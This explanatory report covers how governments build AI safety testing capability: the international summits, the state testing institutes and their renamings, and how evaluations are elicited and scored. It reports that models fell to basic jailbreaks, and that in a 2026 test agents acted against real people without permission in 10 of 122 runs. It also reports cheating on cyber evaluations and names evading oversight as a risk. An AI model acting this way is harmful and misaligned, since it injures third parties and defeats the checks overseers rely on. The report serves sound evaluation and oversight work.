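# National AI safety capability in intergovernmental talks: evaluation, research funding and sustainable development

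## The summits, the institutes and how governments came to test AI

As a working definition, national AI safety capability is a government's own ability to find out what risks AI systems pose and act on what it finds. Governments have held four international summits on AI since November 2023. At the first two, they backed building public bodies to test the technology, but the documents they agreed do not define this capability.

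Governments have only recently sought to test AI themselves. A week before the first summit, Rishi Sunak (2023), then the British prime minister, told a London audience in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He went on to announce a state institute to do such testing. Other governments followed within months.

### Frontier models and how people test them

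Most of the safety discussion at the summits concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes them as the largest models that can do the most things. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed at the first summit, also includes narrow systems, built for one kind of task, if their abilities could cause harm and match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Neither definition sets a threshold for size or test scores. The frontier moves whenever a company releases a more capable model, so government teams that learned to test the models of 2023 have had to keep learning.

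An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. (A system is a model, which is the trained network, plus the software, tools and filters around it.) A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The British institute's first published results, from May 2024, covered all three. Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* that the institute had tested five large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. None could carry out the more complex, time-consuming tasks without human oversight. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and some produced harmful output even when nobody had tried to get round those safeguards. The results apply only to models of early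 2024. The institute did not name the models, so outsiders could not repeat the tests or avoid the weaker products.

Trying out jailbreaks is a form of red teaming, in which people or programs actively try to make a system fail or cause harm. An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model so that readers can compare scores, whereas a red team keeps changing its approach to find one that works. If none does, the result is hard to interpret, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded.

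Methods for testing AI are still being developed. On 24 November 2026, the US government's testing body released a draft for public comment, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, for instance in making a weapon. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the federal government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

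### Why governments depended on companies in 2023

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and over the following year prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, shortened their estimates of how soon AI might match human intelligence. Officials who wanted to know whether to worry had few sources of information outside the companies, which had the models, ran the tests and decided what to publish.

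Sunak objected that this left developers "marking their own homework". He said they were competing to build the best models quickest, and even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. That last argument is the strongest one for a public testing team. An independent private laboratory could check developers' models just as well, but judging how much a model would help a terrorist group may take knowledge that only the state holds.

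He argued that it made no sense to legislate for something nobody yet fully understood, so Britain would first build expertise inside government, starting with a £100 million taskforce. The plan depended on the goodwill of the companies, which had given the UK what he called "privileged access" to their models. British officials could now form their own judgement, but only about models that a company had agreed to show them.

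In the same week as the summit, President Joe Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that required firms working on AI systems relevant to security to disclose safety data to the government, Hemmadi reported. Such an order does not depend on goodwill, but it gives officials the companies' findings, and a government that wants to check them still needs people who can run the tests.

### Four summits, and a fifth in 2027

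The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration; New Zealand joined them in October 2024. On the second day, world leaders and their deputies met AI developers, and a number of the countries and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. In loose terms, governments committed to developing state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Participants also backed an international scientific report on frontier AI, led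 by Bengio.

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. On the first day, heads of state and government, who can speak for their whole governments, met by video, with Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol in the chair (UK government, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). On the second day, ministers met in person, mostly those in charge of technology and science, whose departments would have to do the work.

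Each session produced its own text, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) prints them together. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, which has nine paragraphs and an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. The ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed the lower-ranking Seoul Ministerial Statement, which has nineteen paragraphs and gives much more detail on particular risks, who should assess them and what governments should be able to do.

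The hosts invited China only to the ministers' part of the summit, as at Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chinese representatives attended, but *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, does not list China among the adopters. The Japanese account also helps explain why one document covers both sustainable development and model testing. The ministers held one session on strengthening AI safety and another on "sustainability and resilience", where they discussed energy, the labour market and false information.

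Some critics thought the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. CSIS saw some merit in this criticism but gave more weight to the growing number of institutes, which it expected to increase government capacity dramatically.

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. One of the two days was for heads of state and government. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five agenda topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was no longer in the summit's title and was not a separate topic. According to ThePrint, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the resulting Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for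 People and the Planet. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had founded the first two institutes, refused to sign.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was much larger, with about 118 countries taking part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. At a working session of heads of state and ministers, the Swiss president offered Geneva as the next venue, Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact came out a day later than expected, with 88 endorsers. Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that this time they included both the United States and China, and described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought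 the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That total includes international organisations, so it is not directly comparable with the 28 countries at Bletchley.

The fifth summit is scheduled for 21–22 June 2027 in Geneva. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government's delegate for it is Fabiola Gianotti, who headed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025.

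None of the summit documents is legally binding, so a state that signed one and then did nothing would break no treaty, though its ministers' statements would remain on record. The Council of the European Union classed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument" before approving it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the Indian text as voluntary and non-binding, and a draft that the Council held before that summit referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The signatories of the Bletchley and Seoul texts "resolve", "affirm" and "recognise", but the texts set up no ratification, inspection or penalties. The UK government recorded that several participants at Bletchley suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing.

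### The institutes and the Network

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever it is now called. The leaders in Seoul used a broader definition. Their annex covers public institutions that support safety research, testing "and/or" guidance, so a body can qualify without ever having tested a model.

The UK AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, was the first of the institutes. It opened around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco to be near the leading AI companies.

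The United States launched its institute during the same summit. In June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, an aim that a foreign government relying on its findings would want to consider. In May 2026 it gained agreements for testing before release with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs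 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The US center's position looked weaker by the autumn. According to a wire report that ABC News carried in early November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the "tiny" division had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift came out about two weeks later. Such guidance on method is useful to other testers, but it doesn't replace findings about particular models.

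The European Union gave the role to the European Commission's AI Office, which was set up as a result of the EU's AI Act. Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Singapore had one by the Seoul summit, and South Korea and Canada announced theirs at about the same time. France has the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and Australia also has an institute.

These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of the leaders' annex in Seoul and started work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network took its present name after NIST's centre hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 the members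 completed a first joint guide to good practice in testing.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. All except Kenya signed the leaders' annex in Seoul, as did Germany and Italy, which have no seat of their own. Of the 27 countries whose ministers agreed the Ministerial Statement, nine are members of the Network and another four are represented only through the EU. The other fourteen, including Chile, India, Nigeria and Ukraine, have no seat.

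## What ministers meant by national capability

The summit texts use terms such as "public sector capability", "domestic capacities" and "capacity-building", but none contains the phrase "national AI safety capability". Different groups of governments used these terms for different things. Governments agreed on nothing firmer than this wording, so it matters who chose each term and what they applied it to.

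### Bletchley: one clause and one plan

The Bletchley Declaration covers national capability in half a sentence. In the text the UK government published, the signatories agreed to identify shared risks from frontier AI and understand them scientifically, and to build domestic policies suited to those risks. They listed company transparency, evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools among these policies, followed by "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research". They did not explain what the capability should be relevant to. China and 27 other countries signed this wording, which was loose enough to cover either a team of engineers who attack models or two officials who read companies' reports.

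A smaller group went further the next day, when the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, has the most precise wording of any summit text. The governments "plan" to put money, "depending on their circumstances", into "public sector capability for testing" and into other safety research, including the science of evaluation. The statement therefore connects capability with testing, research and funding, but it gives no amount.

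The ministers also divided the work between developers and governments. Developers would devise and run safety tests and fix the problems they found. Governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They would also share the results, if they could do so safely, with countries where people would use those models. A country with no frontier developer would therefore receive findings but would still have a general duty to protect its citizens. The group also planned to explore lending staff to one another and, "as appropriate", helping developing countries build the capability to test.

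A week later, the British government reported to Parliament on the summit. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says countries had "committed" to what the chair's statement said they "plan" to do. It also gives the clearest official reason for the effort, which was to let governments "directly scrutinise from a technical standpoint". On that view, reading company reports would not be enough. This was Britain's explanation, and the other governments never signed it. The only milestone was for the UK institute, which was to have its testing process ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies would release in 2024.

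### Seoul: roles without a size

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' texts in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government reproduces, they supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". Supervisory bodies are the closest the Seoul texts come to an organisation with power over companies. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as monitoring harms and incidents, jointly creating evaluations and "the mutual strengthening of research, testing, and guidance capacities". The last of these presupposes that each partner already has some capacity, which was a fair assumption for these eleven signatories but not for most of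 the countries whose ministers met the next day.

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the hosts' programme for the ministers, gives the aim of the first session as strengthening "the international community's ability to respond to serious AI risks". National institutes would present their work as contributions to that aim. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which came out of the day, deals with national ability in four paragraphs.

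In paragraph P2 of the preamble, the ministers acknowledge "our different domestic capacities" and affirm that they intend to take "meaningful steps" to gain the benefits of AI while addressing its risks. They do not specify what the capacities are for. The phrase works as a proviso, much like "depending on their circumstances" at Bletchley, so Rwanda would not be expected to do the same as the United States.

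The tasks for governments are in paragraph 1.2. The ministers recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions, and an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed there that could pose severe risks. They also accepted a role, alongside companies and academics, in identifying the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe unless someone reduces it.

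The ministers' wording on evaluation is weaker than Bletchley's. The smaller group there had spoken of "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", while the ministers would only promote them. An external evaluator can be anyone outside the developer, including a private laboratory, so a minister can promote evaluations without employing anyone able to run one. As at Bletchley, the role covers only models developed at home, and few of the 27 countries had a frontier developer, so most gained no testing role. The ministers also listed what a risk assessment might consider, including a model's abilities, its safeguards, the setting in which people use it and its reach. The last two depend on local facts, such as which banks and hospitals have adopted a model, and a government can establish those without the developer's help.

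In paragraph 1.6, the ministers affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes in international cooperation. They planned to share good practice and test datasets and to work together on testing guidelines through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". This wording allowed a country without an institute to sign and use a ministry department instead, and no country undertook to found one. The ministers also recognised that testing methods need to take account of different cultures and languages. Smaller countries can help with this, because a tester in California may well miss a dangerous answer in Swahili.

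Paragraph 3.2 is about capacity-building, which usually means help for a country in developing skills, institutions and infrastructure. The ministers wanted to work with developing countries "to enhance their capabilities in AI design, development and utilization". Testing is not on that list, although the smaller group at Bletchley had mentioned it six months earlier. The one Seoul paragraph about helping others to become capable is therefore about making and using AI. (Paragraphs 2.4 and 3.3 bring in the environment and the UN development goals.)

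The ministers' verbs also differ by topic. In the six paragraphs on safety, they "recognize", "affirm", "plan" and "aim". They say they are "committed" only in the sections on innovation and inclusivity, for instance to education and to making AI resources more available.

Governments set no staffing level, budget or test of success for countries in any of these texts. The closest thing to a check was an item in the Seoul programme, under which "a limited number of participants" would tell the other leaders how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises. There is a case for this vagueness, since a staffing figure that suited Washington would have kept most countries from signing, and a fixed test would have become outdated with the next generation of models. But it makes a signature very weak evidence of ability. Nine of the 27 countries are not among the main participants that Japan's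 Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists for the day, so some ministers may have agreed to the text without attending in person. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* took its headline from the passage on chips and left testing out of its summary of the statement.

China, by contrast, did attend. It endorsed the Bletchley clause on public sector capability, but neither of the texts that give governments a role in the external testing of models.

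### What Paris and New Delhi kept

Most of this language was gone by February 2025. The Paris statement, published in full by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not mention external evaluations, safety institutes or severe risks. It also contains no thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on risks to reliable information.

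The Paris statement kept capacity-building and expanded it. The signatories wanted to help developing countries "build AI capacities", and a new platform for public interest AI would support projects in data, computing, talent and "audit", among other things. Audit is the closest of these to testing, but the statement does not specify who would audit what. The summit also added new sources of information for governments, including an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. These would study AI's effects on power grids and labour markets, which would not require them to examine a model.

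The New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the word "safety". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation. They also noted the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can use and adapt. The collection could save a government months of work if it has at least a few engineers to run the tools. The declaration also mentions training for public officials, but lists it with AI literacy and vocational courses, which suggests that the training is in general skills.

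The Indian ministry now lists 92 endorsers, including Russia and Iran. Eleven governments backed the promise to invest in public testing. Wide agreement may have required dropping some of the content, though the hosts' interests and the government in Washington also changed.

### A working definition

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told reporters that he had asked everyone he met at the Seoul summit what safety meant to them and had "a different answer from each person", according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*. He thought companies could not settle the question alone, and doubted that they would get it right if they did.

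Governments can define safety capability without agreeing on what safety is, because a government's ability to investigate a risk does not depend on whether its neighbours rank that risk first. Disagreement still affects whom a government should hire, since a team that studies discrimination in lending needs different people from one that studies pathogens.

The Bletchley signatories supplied most of the structure themselves. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and to sustain their understanding as AI became more capable. They were describing what states would do together. Applied to a single state, the same words give a definition with four parts:

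- Finding out: the government can run or direct evaluations, and has enough access to the models to do it properly.
- Understanding: it carries out or pays for research that explains the results, including why a safeguard failed and whether a test measures what it seems to measure.
- Acting: it has the authority, or some other means, to respond. It might order a repair or delay a release, and it might also warn hospitals or prepare the police.
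- Lasting: the money and the staff survive from one generation of models to the next, and from one government to the next.

The summit texts support these parts unevenly. Finding out and understanding have the most support, which comes from the plan to invest in testing and research. Support for acting comes from the frameworks in paragraph 1.2 and the passing mention of supervisory bodies. The broad reading of acting, which includes warnings and preparation, fits what the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Seoul summit. The Star reported her saying that governments must also reduce risk "outside these models" so that society becomes resilient. Lasting has hardly any support, since no summit text mentions permanent funding or posts. It still belongs in the definition, because a team that could test the models of 2024 and then dissolved is of no use now.

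This capability is different from both a country's AI industry and its general AI readiness. An industry gives a government engineers to recruit and executives to question, but companies can keep what they know about their models to themselves unless they are required to share it. General AI readiness is how well a country can use AI, including its networks, data centres and workers' skills. Paragraph 3.2 and most of the New Delhi text are about readiness. A country that becomes readier may need more safety capability, since more of its hospitals and banks will depend on models it cannot check.

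Regulatory power, the right to forbid or to fine, is only part of the ability to act. A company's own safety work may be larger and technically better than anything a ministry can afford, and governments at both Bletchley and Seoul gave developers a particular responsibility for it. But the company decides what to look for and what to publish, which is why Sunak objected to companies marking their own homework.

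### Three invented countries

Arden is home to two of the world's leading AI companies, but its government employs nobody who can test a model. The companies brief the minister before each release, which is more than most governments get. Suppose one company reports that its new model would not meaningfully help someone make a pathogen. The minister cannot find out whether the testers tried hard enough or whether the company left out a worse result. Arden could probably stop the release, because the company's offices and staff are in its jurisdiction, but it would have to rely on the company's own account to decide. Under the definition, Arden has no safety capability yet, but it has the shortest route to acquiring some, because the engineers already live there and the companies would find it hard to refuse their own government.

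Belmar has forty public engineers and plenty of computing power, but no developer will let them examine a model before release. They can still download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and test them as thoroughly as anyone. For closed models, they have to wait for the release and then buy access like other customers, with the safeguards switched on. They can then learn what the public can get out of a model, but not easily what it would do for a thief who had copied it and removed the safeguards.

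Belmar can fully examine open-weight models, but it learns about closed models late and only in part. How much this capability is worth depends on which models pose the danger. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, Belmar's engineers can soon examine similar abilities themselves. If the gap is years, they are studying risks that appeared in closed models years earlier. Any statement that a country "has capability" therefore needs to specify which models it can examine.

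Suppose a country called Corvia has a strict AI safety law but no engineers. Companies must file a safety report before selling a frontier model there, and the fines for not doing so are large. When officials receive a four-hundred-page report, they can check that there is text under every required heading, but they can't tell whether the tests would have caught a dangerous ability. They can approve every complete report or refuse every one that alarms them, but neither approach depends much on how risky the model is. The law still helps officials learn more, because companies disclose more when they fear a fine and employees have somewhere to report concerns. Corvia is therefore better off than a country with neither law nor engineers. It could also hire foreign auditors, though someone in Corvia would then have to judge the auditors.

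Belmar has the most capability of the three. Its engineers have some first-hand knowledge and can publish a warning without a statute. Arden and Corvia have more power but would be using it with only partial knowledge, so a score that added up the four parts would overstate their capability.

Belmar's position is also the easiest to lose. If Arden's companies offered Belmar's engineers three times their pay, the government could be left within a year with expensive computers and no engineers.

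### The renamings of 2025

Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names. Some observers concluded that governments had narrowed the purpose of these bodies. Others thought the same people were doing the same work under names that new governments found easier to defend.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But the institute's stated remit narrowed. The government added that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", whereas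 ministers had told Parliament in November 2023 that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to the loss of control over AI.

Kyle (2025) explained the institute's new remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also acknowledged that danger might come from "the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. Britain's institute thus dropped bias and took on criminal misuse, while its ability to investigate the gravest risks was unchanged. A government that regards discrimination as the main harm from AI would reasonably consider dropping bias a loss.

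The US nearly kept the word "safety" in the name of its AI institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that an early draft of the announcement left the body with largely the same responsibilities. Five days later it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". According to the statement, the center would test models for risks to national security, look for hidden backdoors in the systems of America's adversaries, assess international competition in AI, and help to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

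The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the word "demonstrable" could narrow its work. The ministers in Seoul, including the American one, had named a model evading human oversight as a severe risk, but in the same paragraph they had noted the need for more evidence on highly autonomous models. An official who wanted to set that risk aside could say it was not yet demonstrable.

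In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the change marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Both can be right, because Carson was judging the center's tasks and Carvao the purpose they would serve. Carson also had a reason to stress continuity, because he was asking lawmakers to give the center more resources and authority.

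The Network was the last to change its name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported the change, which the UK government attributed to "evolving priorities" and to the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. The ten members stayed the same. The words "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" in the new name cover investigating and understanding but not acting, which the Network had no authority to do. The new name also drops "Institutes", a word that never fit the European Commission's AI Office.

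The American center's second renaming is part of President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI" everywhere. In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) recounts how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter's use of "AI" during a telecommunications failure that had grounded every flight in the country. At the center, the change seems to be only in wording, since the sentence in which NIST describes its role is the same as in 2025 except that "SI" replaces "AI".

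But a list of tasks shows only what an office is supposed to do. In the autumn of 2026, the center's published research had halted and its staff were reporting to the White House. The center's name caused neither problem. Staff had been asked to report there informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which calls the center an independent division of the Commerce Department. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Such a law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to remake the office by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

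## Evaluation capacity: what a government testing team must be able to do

This section follows one evaluation from start to finish to show what a government testing team needs. It is set in Belmar, the invented country with forty public engineers and no early access to models. A company has just released a model that seems able to break into computer networks. Belmar's health minister must decide whether hospitals should replace their oldest software this winter, which would delay other work, and she asks the engineers for advice.

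### From a minister's question to a set of tasks

In a 2026 paper, INESIA, the French institute, advised evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to UK AISI's summary, they should first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. By that advice, if the minister means to replace the software whatever the engineers find, they should spend their time on something else. This step takes almost no resources, but it requires an official who knows what the government could do and a head of testing who is willing to turn a minister down.

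Then they have to define the risk. "Can this model hack?" is too vague, since a model that saves a professional an hour is a different problem from one that lets a beginner do a professional's work. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from one to three years for an "apprentice" to at least ten for an "expert". Belmar might ask whether a criminal at apprentice level could use the model to get from one stolen password to patient records. The engineers probably don't know how hospitals lay out their networks or which gangs attack them, so they need help from hospital technicians and the police. The British institute has some of this knowledge in-house because it recruits from intelligence agencies as well as universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British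 lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Tasks vary widely in cost. Question sets that a computer can mark are the cheapest to run, though not to write. The AI Security Institute has more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, and it had specialists with PhDs answer them to provide a baseline for models' scores. The specialists scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Other tasks ask for a long piece of work, such as a complete laboratory procedure. In agent tasks, the model has to take many steps by itself in a simulated setting. One example is a cyber range, a network of computers built as a target, where the model shows its progress by finding hidden snippets of text. Belmar needs a cyber range laid out like a hospital, which could take several engineers months to build.

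Uplift studies also need human volunteers. In one British study, people without scientific training wrote procedures for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54% of the model group had too, but a minister could easily misread "4.7 times" as 94%.

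Belmar does not need to write all its own software. The UK's AI Security Institute made Inspect, its framework for running tests, freely available in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. The institute says Inspect helps testers write prompts, give a model tools, hold conversations over several turns and have a second model mark the answers. In June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, which sets out a testing platform in five layers. An individual researcher can use one component, or an organisation can copy the whole design, which the institute calls "building their own AISI".

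The free software does not include the most sensitive tasks, because the institute withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. A published task may also end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Belmar's engineers will have to write the hospital tasks themselves and keep them secret.

### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and computing time. Much of it is improving the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in stages. The AI Security Institute once spent two weeks on this for a single model. Its engineers rewrote the instructions, improved the tool through which the model typed commands and changed how the system handled long tasks. The model itself did not change, but its success rate on cyber tasks rose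 by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing an unimproved one needed.

A testing team also needs enough computing time. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising the usual caps on computing changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to move. In its scaffold experiment, the institute had allowed 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt. At that limit, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks could use up to a billion tokens, and Belmar would have to budget for them before knowing whether the results would be useful.

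How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends partly on the attacker. Two weeks of work fairly approximates what a small criminal group would do, but a hostile state could spend a year. Companies also want to hire people who are good at elicitation. The New York Times reported that British testers below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages to take the job.

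A well-elicited model can do damage during the test itself. When the Trends Report appeared, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But on 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had given agents a cyber challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, conditions similar to an attacker's. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

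The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Several of its teams worked on this with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Even the best-resourced government testers needed about two months and help from a national security agency, so Belmar should decide who will monitor its cyber range before it switches anything on. Cutting off the internet altogether would be safer, but it would remove a tool that real attackers have, so the tests might understate the danger.

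### Scoring and the margin of error

Some tasks can be scored automatically because the model either finds the hidden text or does not, but others need judgement. Britain's AI Security Institute uses language models to grade laboratory procedures from 1 to 10, where a grade below 5 means an essential component is missing, and it has had some of the procedures tried in a real laboratory to check the grades. A testing team must check passes as well as failures, because a model that gets the answer by a route the designers never intended has not shown the hacking ability being tested. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Finding such cases requires someone to read the transcripts, and the institute has released tools to help, including Inspect Scout and Transect.

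Suppose Belmar's model makes one attempt at each of 40 tasks and solves 10. Its success rate, p, is 10/40, or 25%. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of all the hospital tasks the engineers might have set, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of tasks. This gives the square root of 0.25 × 0.75/40, or about 6.8 percentage points. A rough 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 12% to 38%. The minister could fairly say that she learns very little from this result. With 100 successes in 400 tasks, the rate is still 25%, but the range shrinks to between 21% and 29%. Ten times as many tasks make the range only about three times narrower, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

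Repeating tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but it reduces uncertainty less predictably. The AI Security Institute usually makes ten attempts at each task, works out a success rate for each, and divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. If Belmar's model always solved the same ten tasks and always failed the other thirty, ten attempts at each would leave the range at 12% to 38%. If it had a one-in-four chance of solving each task, the range would narrow to 21% to 29%, as though there had been 400 tasks. The institute has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is good enough.

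Testing on more tasks does not correct for weak elicitation. Suppose two more weeks of work on the scaffold would have raised the model's success rate from 25% to 35%, about the gain the British testers saw. A criminal who did that work could attack hospitals with a model that succeeds at 35% of tasks. The range from 40 tasks, 12% to 38%, includes that figure, but the range from 400 tasks does not, and with 4,000 tasks the engineers would report 24% to 26%. The formula accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for tools the testers never tried. A team with a fixed budget may therefore do better to write fewer tasks and spend more time on elicitation.

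### When a test finds nothing

Tests are better at showing that a danger is present than that it is absent. If the model reaches the patient records, the engineers know it can, but if it fails at every task, they have much weaker evidence that it can't. For 0 successes in 40 tasks, the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. A better rule of thumb is that the true success rate could be as high as about 3 divided by the number of tasks, or 7.5% for 40 tasks. Even a low rate can matter because attackers can try repeatedly. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 40 tasks about two times in three, but an attacker who used it for 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

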